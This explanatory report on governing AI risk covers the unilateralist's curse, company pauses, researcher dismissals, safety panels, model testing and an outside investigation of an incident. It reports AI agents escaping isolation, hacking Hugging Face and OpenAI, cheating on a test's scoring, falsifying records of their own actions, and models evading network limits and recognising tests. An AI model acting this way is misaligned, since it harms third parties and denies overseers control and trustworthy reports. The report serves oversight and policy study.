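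| Rule | Harmful act goes ahead | Beneficial act doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any one party can act | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Any one party can block | 0.00003% | 23% |
| The majority decides | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes only reflect national interests, but others may come from an honest misjudgement of the common good. An AI treaty that took effect only after every major power had ratified it could be blocked by a single power for the same reasons.

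A veto is still the better rule when the harmful act can't be undone and the beneficial one can wait. In the invented example of a company deciding whether to release a model, a mistaken release was far worse than a mistaken delay. The case for a veto is weaker when delay itself does serious harm.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone make themselves less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the curse. The simplest of their three ways to follow it is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. That can fail if the parties don't know who else is in the same position, or if the evidence is dangerous to share. People may also still disagree after hearing everything, as the sceptics and concerned participants did in 2023.

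Each party can also allow for the curse in its own judgement. A company inclined to go ahead can ask whether it would still want to if it knew that everyone else had considered the question and decided against it. This requires a higher bar for acting. In their model, the value of an act is typically about 1 point above or below zero, and each party's estimate is typically off by about 1 point. A party on its own should act on any estimate above zero. With two parties, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

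In their model, if an act is really worth −1 and four parties act on any positive estimate, there is about a 50% chance that somebody does it. If all four wait for an estimate above 1, the chance falls to about 9%. For an act worth +1, the higher bar only lowers the chance from nearly 100% to 94%. Companies could not calculate real thresholds this precisely, though, because they don't know how many rivals are close or how accurate anyone's estimates are.

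The third way is to keep one's own opinion but let the group decide, which they sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the curse, because only one person's mistake would matter. More practical rules are to follow existing laws and customs, to hold a majority vote, or to act only if one thinks the others would have voted in favour. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium lasted until the following February, when scientists at a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

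It isn't obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to carry out an act only because they thought it was a bad idea and never developed the means. A vote among frontier labs would therefore be biased toward going ahead, since it would exclude everyone who had decided against building such systems. It would also exclude the billions of people whom the result would affect. Bostrom and colleagues also see a case for excluding a party that wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result.

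*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, stresses that history doesn't clearly support the principle, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues admitting this. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them was wrong, so an imagined vote among them would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues answer that the successes of people who acted alone may simply be more memorable than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been too obedient for other reasons. That answer is plausible but hard to test. The objection is strongest for acts that reveal wrongdoing, and weaker for training an AI system, where the harm might be permanent.

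### Holding back in 2026

AI companies do sometimes hold back. In 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos, its model most capable of hacking, and in June released a safer version instead. Axios quotes Dianne Penn, a product and research manager at Anthropic, who said the company was being "deliberately more conservative". But *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic argued its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Christiano's example of a Claude agent that hacked a software maintainer's email in a government test suggests that Anthropic was too confident.

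OpenAI went further, announcing on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, one stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face attack and the company's doubts about Astra's hacking ability as the main reasons. The new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons.

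The August pause is weak evidence of what a company does voluntarily, because OpenAI's framework already required it. A second pause is better evidence. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that on 20 September a research model in training used a flaw in the settings for DNS, the internet's address system, to get limited internet access and send a question to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days and restarted on 1 October with no live internet access.

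Supporters of company discretion can point out that OpenAI's own monitor caught the model and that the company stopped work and told the public. Critics can reply that a model got out only a month after OpenAI described new controls to keep models off the internet. Both are right, because the company responded well to an accident that its precautions had failed to prevent.

During the second pause, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. The model's persistence was a problem, and in tests it was also less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the decision and suggested that Anthropic respond by holding back its own strongest models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as fairly routine, since users wouldn't have liked the model.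 If so, holding it back served both OpenAI's commercial interest and public safety, and the case doesn't show what the company would do if the two conflicted.

The pauses lasted two weeks and 11 days respectively, so we also can't tell from them whether a company would stop for a year while its rivals continued. Outsiders learn mainly about the restraint companies choose to announce, and much less about the times an executive overruled a worried colleague. No one knows whether the paused training would have done any harm.

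### The dismissal of three researchers

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR, the outside organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him, but not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied leaking its secrets, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

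OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it was about to sign contracts with outside safety assessors. In its full statement, printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI didn't specify what the three did.

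An outsider can't tell who is right, because a company that had caught a serious leak could have issued the same statement as one that wanted to silence its critics. But the dispute does show that the same company can control the evidence, the investigation and the jobs of the people best placed to contradict it.

Even if OpenAI's dismissals were justified, they could make other staff less willing to speak up. Suppose 200 employees know of a real danger that their company is hiding, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it outside the company. The chance that at least one reports it is 87%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, that falls to 18%. The unilateralist's curse helps here, because one person is enough to reveal the danger. But the same arithmetic applies to 200 people who might wrongly leak something dangerous, so a company has legitimate reasons to restrict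 sensitive information.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses this conflict. Staff can report violations anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among those who receive it. This protects people who report inside the company, but it would not have settled a dispute over what an employee may tell METR.

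### Asking for limits on everyone

Many people inside AI companies don't want the companies to manage the danger alone. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Axios observed in August that the frontier companies had all adopted the bland word "pacing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. The letter is good evidence that concern is common among staff, but it can't show what most employees think, because the signers were self-selected. Signers who want the tools may also disagree about when to use them.

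In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants the law to require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier labs, and to let the government block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, although Axios had described an Anthropic post in June as calling for a global one.

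David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes its own regulation to suit itself, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because large companies can afford assessments and testers more easily than a new rival can. But the plan would also take some decisions away from Amodei, and a rule that suits Anthropic might still reduce the danger. By the formula for the curse, a modest improvement in judgement at every company reduces the danger more than perfect judgement at one, so the content of the rules matters more than the proposer's motives.

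Companies that try to slow down together without a law also risk antitrust lawsuits. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

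The subscribers' argument has some logic, because antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to offer customers less. The defendants can answer that several people can publicly support the same idea without making an agreement. Whatever the court decides, the suit shows why two of Bostrom and colleagues' remedies, sharing reasoning and taking a vote, are riskier for companies than they were for the microbiologists of 1974. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but said they would welcome regulators' guidance on what companies may discuss.

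## What can institutions do that no individual can?

Clearer antitrust guidance would let AI companies share information about a dangerous model. Somebody would still have to collect the evidence, test the models, investigate accidents and punish companies that break the rules. An expert can advise on any of these jobs but can hardly do one alone, because the work takes money, legal powers or the trust of rival companies, and it has to continue after the expert retires.

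### Pooling the evidence

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a team of researchers writes it with feedback from an advisory panel. The UN, the EU, the OECD and 29 countries each nominated one panel member for the latest edition, published in February 2026, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) describes the advisers as giving "technical feedback only". The 2026 edition has 220 pages and 1,451 references. One person reading a reference every working day would need almost six years to finish them.

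In the first edition, the contributors wrote that they still disagreed on questions "minor and major", and they recommend no policies. According to an unusual disclaimer, the first edition does not represent the views of the governments, of any individual writer or even of Bengio, although he has ultimate responsibility for it. This fits well with Hardwig's idea that some knowledge belongs only to a group, and it also means that no named person vouches for every sentence.

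The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve in a personal capacity, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel's preliminary report (2026) came out on 1 July, in time for the first UN dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. The members affirmed their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning they were not unanimous. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that Ressa summed up the panel's conclusions by saying that the pace is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed. She said that "no expert today can promise you" that the most advanced systems will obey instructions.

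Having two panels is less of a safeguard than it appears, because at least five of the UN panel's members, including Bengio, also worked on the 2025 edition of the safety report. If the panel and the report reach the same conclusion, governments should not count it as two independent opinions.

People often compare these bodies to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which governments set up in 1988. Scientists write its assessments, but government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That makes it awkward for governments to reject the summary later, but it also lets them soften it. Neither AI panel needs such approval, so both can write more freely and much faster. The climate panel's last full assessment took about eight years, while the UN panel published its first report within eleven months of the resolution that created it. However, a minister who never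 agreed to a finding can ignore it more easily.

Even that may be too slow. Writing on the first safety report ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than any earlier model on several hard tests. Bengio added a note admitting that many experts, including him, had until recently thought success on one of those tests was out of reach. Both panels now publish updates between their main reports. The UN panel's first came ten weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and its next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's page on the *Preliminary Report*.

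The panel announced that first update in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It concluded that the attack combined a goal nobody intended, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat that uncertainty as a sign of safety. This is roughly what Lohn asked of experts, since it separates the evidence for danger from the evidence against it.

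### Testing models

A panel that summarises research depends on somebody doing the research. The British government set up the institute now called the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test frontier models for dangerous abilities. For the December hacking test, its staff used models with the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers can't get, and a simulated company network that few universities could afford to build and maintain.

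Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. In August 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Three months later the two institutes published the results of a joint test of an Anthropic model.

Both institutes started without any legal power to demand a model. A company that agrees to testing can also withdraw, or supply the model too late for the results to change anything. After the Hugging Face attack, Senator Maria Cantwell argued at a hearing for a strong federal testing system, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The UN panel found that most other countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models at all.

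Better access would not solve everything. The panel also reported that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and giving misleading results. And testers can have accidents, as when the Claude agent hacked a software maintainer's email during one of the UK institute's tests.

Tests tied to release also miss models that a company keeps for itself. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI said it had not intended for production, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is more promising. It tried this earlier in 2026, and its progress report (METR, 2026) explains that deep access let it set an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its previous projects had needed.

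Tests run by a single institute can still all share that institute's mistakes. *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a government tester calling for "a wide ecosystem of third-party evaluators".

### Investigating the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face shut out the last of OpenAI's agents on 13 July. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

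They received about 1,300 unedited records of what the agents had done and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. They also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how their hacking test was scored and cared less about stealing the answers. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake and had looked for a way to cheat. Some also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications.

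Outsiders learned a good deal from this investigation that they could not have learned from OpenAI's word alone. But the investigators needed OpenAI's permission, while air crash investigators have legal authority to investigate.

| | METR at OpenAI | US National Transportation Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | OpenAI agreed to it | The law requires it after civil aviation accidents |
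| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI | The board chooses |
| Evidence | What OpenAI supplied | The board can inspect wreckage and subpoena records |
| Editing | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The board decides what to publish |
| Time | Six days on site, report within about six weeks | Usually one to two years |

METR's agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own computers. So METR could not find the cause of this attack and check the repair, as NASA's engineers had done after the Apollo fire.

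The investigators noticed gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice to fill them. On the first visit they had fewer than 300 records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had nearly all the relevant ones. OpenAI deserves credit for this, but an accident board would not have needed its goodwill to get the records.

Whether OpenAI held back anything important is in dispute. METR stated that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except in the places METR had marked. One marked removal concerned how the main model was trained and used. Senator Josh Hawley complained on 9 September that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*. In a letter of the same date, published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), Richard Blumenthal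 asked whether the company had restricted the investigators' access. METR could be right about its seven questions even if the senators are right to want answers to others.

METR's staff knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They admitted that this affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. Air accident investigators have less reason to worry about this, because an airline can't turn them away.

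The investigators also had far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. One of these agents described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR saw no sign that the model had lied but could not rule it out. Air crash investigators don't have to worry that the aircraft altered the evidence or misreported it.

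An accident board starts work after the damage is done. To catch problems earlier, NASA has run a confidential system since 1976 for pilots and others to report near misses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar channel for AI, with legal protection for people who report in good faith. AI companies may have many incidents to report. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee as telling *Time* that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company.

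### Enforcing rules

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

How much this helps depends partly on the standard that companies must meet. A code of practice under the Act calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling the most serious risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods and that experts don't agree on what they are. A company could therefore argue for a long time about whether it had complied.

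The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. That could matter in another incident like the one at Hugging Face, since OpenAI was testing its agents and had not meant to sell the main model. The Commission might answer that GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a few of the attacking agents, was already on sale.

Others want private firms to do the checking. Hadfield and Clark (2026), whom Bodkin and colleagues discuss, call for governments to license private regulators that would verify whether AI developers comply with public rules. A bill on such verifiers was advancing in California's legislature by early September, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*. In Congress, six House members from both parties proposed a bill under which developers of the most powerful models would undergo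 security audits by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce. Representative Lieu's office reported on that bill and another that would let federal authorities halt AI models.

Private verifiers could pay salaries closer to those at frontier labs, and could change a test without waiting for parliament. But companies could shop around for the most lenient verifier. Before 2008, the banks that sold mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and many with the top rating later collapsed in value.

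An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a remedy. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state regulator to change the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

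The second checks would be harder to arrange for AI, because a judgement about a model's goals is much harder to check than a pollution reading. Random assignment and central payment should still help. The experts Jackson and colleagues consulted favoured similar separation, and thought no organisation should both work for a developer and audit it.

### Building a shared model of the risk

Those 22 experts had met at a workshop about risk models. A risk model traces the steps from an AI system's abilities to real harm and gives each step a probability, like the chain of five judgements about a deliberate epidemic. Few people know both a field such as virology and how AI is changing it, so a risk model needs several authors.

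Some participants thought AI companies should have to produce the basic models, since they know their systems best. Independent evaluators could then challenge and extend those models with their own evidence. Others pointed to insurers and product-testing laboratories as examples of combining expertise with standard tests. Most of the design remains unsettled, and the workshop mainly produced a list of questions.

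Participants agreed more about updating. They wanted maintainers to revise a model when something important changes, such as the release of a much stronger AI system, and not only on fixed dates. To do that, somebody has to keep a register of every assumption and its evidence. If one entry reads "novices cannot do this laboratory work" and a new trial shows that they can, the maintainers know at once which number to change, even if the person who chose it left years ago.

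They also expected several models to be better than one. For example, one group might estimate that AI-assisted hacking causes $2 billion a year in damage, and another might estimate $200 million. If both find that faster software repairs would prevent more damage than stricter checks on customers, a government can choose repairs without settling which estimate is right.

Agreement on the total risk would be harder to trust, because there are no records of AI catastrophes to check a model against, as there are for floods. A model covers only the scenarios its authors thought of, so its total may be too low. Most models also treat the steps of an attack as independent, which makes the total too low if a single ability determines success at several steps. Estimating how the quantities in a model depend on each other soon becomes unmanageable, because five quantities form ten pairs and ten form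 45.

One proposed shortcut is to use AI systems in place of scarce experts. This would let the systems being assessed help estimate their own danger, so Jackson and colleagues want human oversight and much more testing of the idea.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

All these bodies assume that better organisation can prevent disasters. But the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have a serious accident, however well people run it. He called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't see at the time. He called it tightly coupled if one event leads quickly to the next, leaving little time to step in.

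His leading case was Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In 1979 a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators thought the valve had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. They believed the reactor had too much water and cut the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that engineers had added for safety came loose, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. Perrow also saw a conflict over who should be in charge, because complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, while tightly coupled systems need central control and drilled responses. He thought societies should abandon nuclear power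 and nuclear weapons.

Around the same time, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed to contradict him. They watched air traffic controllers, a nuclear plant and the crews of aircraft carriers, who land jets on a short moving deck with very few accidents. They found that these organisations train constantly and duplicate important jobs. On carriers, the highest-ranking person decides in quiet periods, but the person who knows most decides when the deck is busy, and very junior sailors can stop a landing.

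People there also had reason to admit mistakes. In one well-known story, a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The officers sent the aircraft in the air to land ashore until somebody found the tool. The next day they praised the sailor at a ceremony.

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on the US nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long list of near misses in the files, although no weapon had ever gone off by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a faulty alarm sent pilots to fighters carrying nuclear weapons, and an officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow, and that organisations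 often fail to learn from such events because nobody wants to report them.

The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations with good records, some of which may just have been lucky. Still, AI developers can measure themselves against the researchers' findings.

| What the reliable organisations had | AI development now |
|---|---|
| Thousands of similar operations to learn from | Yes for everyday use, no for the first weeks of a new model |
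| Equipment that changes slowly | No, companies may replace a model within months |
| Staff who can stop work at once | Partly, as at OpenAI since August |
| Praise for admitting mistakes | Uncertain, especially since OpenAI's disputed dismissals |
| Regular inspection by outsiders | Mostly by invitation |
| Safety ahead of output | Hard to sustain while rivals compete |

By this measure AI development meets few of the conditions, and the pace of change looks like the hardest problem to fix. The staff of a frontier lab are always learning to run something new, so they don't get the repeated practice that makes an aircraft carrier's crew better at landings.

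The Hugging Face attack partly fits Perrow's theory. Faulty test questions, a shared software store and possibly, according to one researcher, the agents' training to work together all contributed, though each was fairly harmless alone. But the UN panel's more ordinary explanation was that OpenAI had overlooked basic security, which better management could have fixed. Both explanations can be true. If Perrow was even half right, regulators should ask companies to add monitors and also to simplify and slow down their systems, for instance by running fewer agents at once and isolating them properly.

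### Slow rules and close ties

US bank regulators have one of the most mature systems for managing the risks of mathematical models. Since 2011 they have expected banks to document their models, log problems and fix them. When the regulators revised this guidance in 2026, they left out generative AI and AI agents, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". That is defensible, since detailed rules might have been out of date within a year, but it leaves banks without this guidance for the models they understand least.

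International standards can avoid this problem by being general, but their generality limits what they check. OpenAI and Anthropic are both certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Bodkin and colleagues note that its auditors check whether management processes exist, not whether the staff understand what they are building.

Aviation is often cited as a model for AI safety, and it also shows how a good regulator can become too close to an industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

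Governments depend on AI companies even more, for the models, the records and often the people. METR refused payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits, without which it could not have read the records in time. Companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the first safety report. None of this shows that anybody changed a finding to suit a company, and experts with no ties to the companies would know much less. But this dependence is a reason to publish the terms of access, as METR did.

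Involving many institutions can also blur responsibility, as involving many people does inside a company. Fortune (2026) describes an argument over the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's use of the word "civilizations" for the agents' networks. Critics complained that this drew attention away from OpenAI, whose security and monitoring had been lax. Fortune's writer agreed but thought the comparison helped non-specialists understand what had happened.

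Outside checks can have the same effect. Someone who hears that independent experts investigated the attack may assume that they also checked whether OpenAI's repairs would work. METR's agreement excluded that question, as METR said in its report. Another body would need access and a mandate to answer it.
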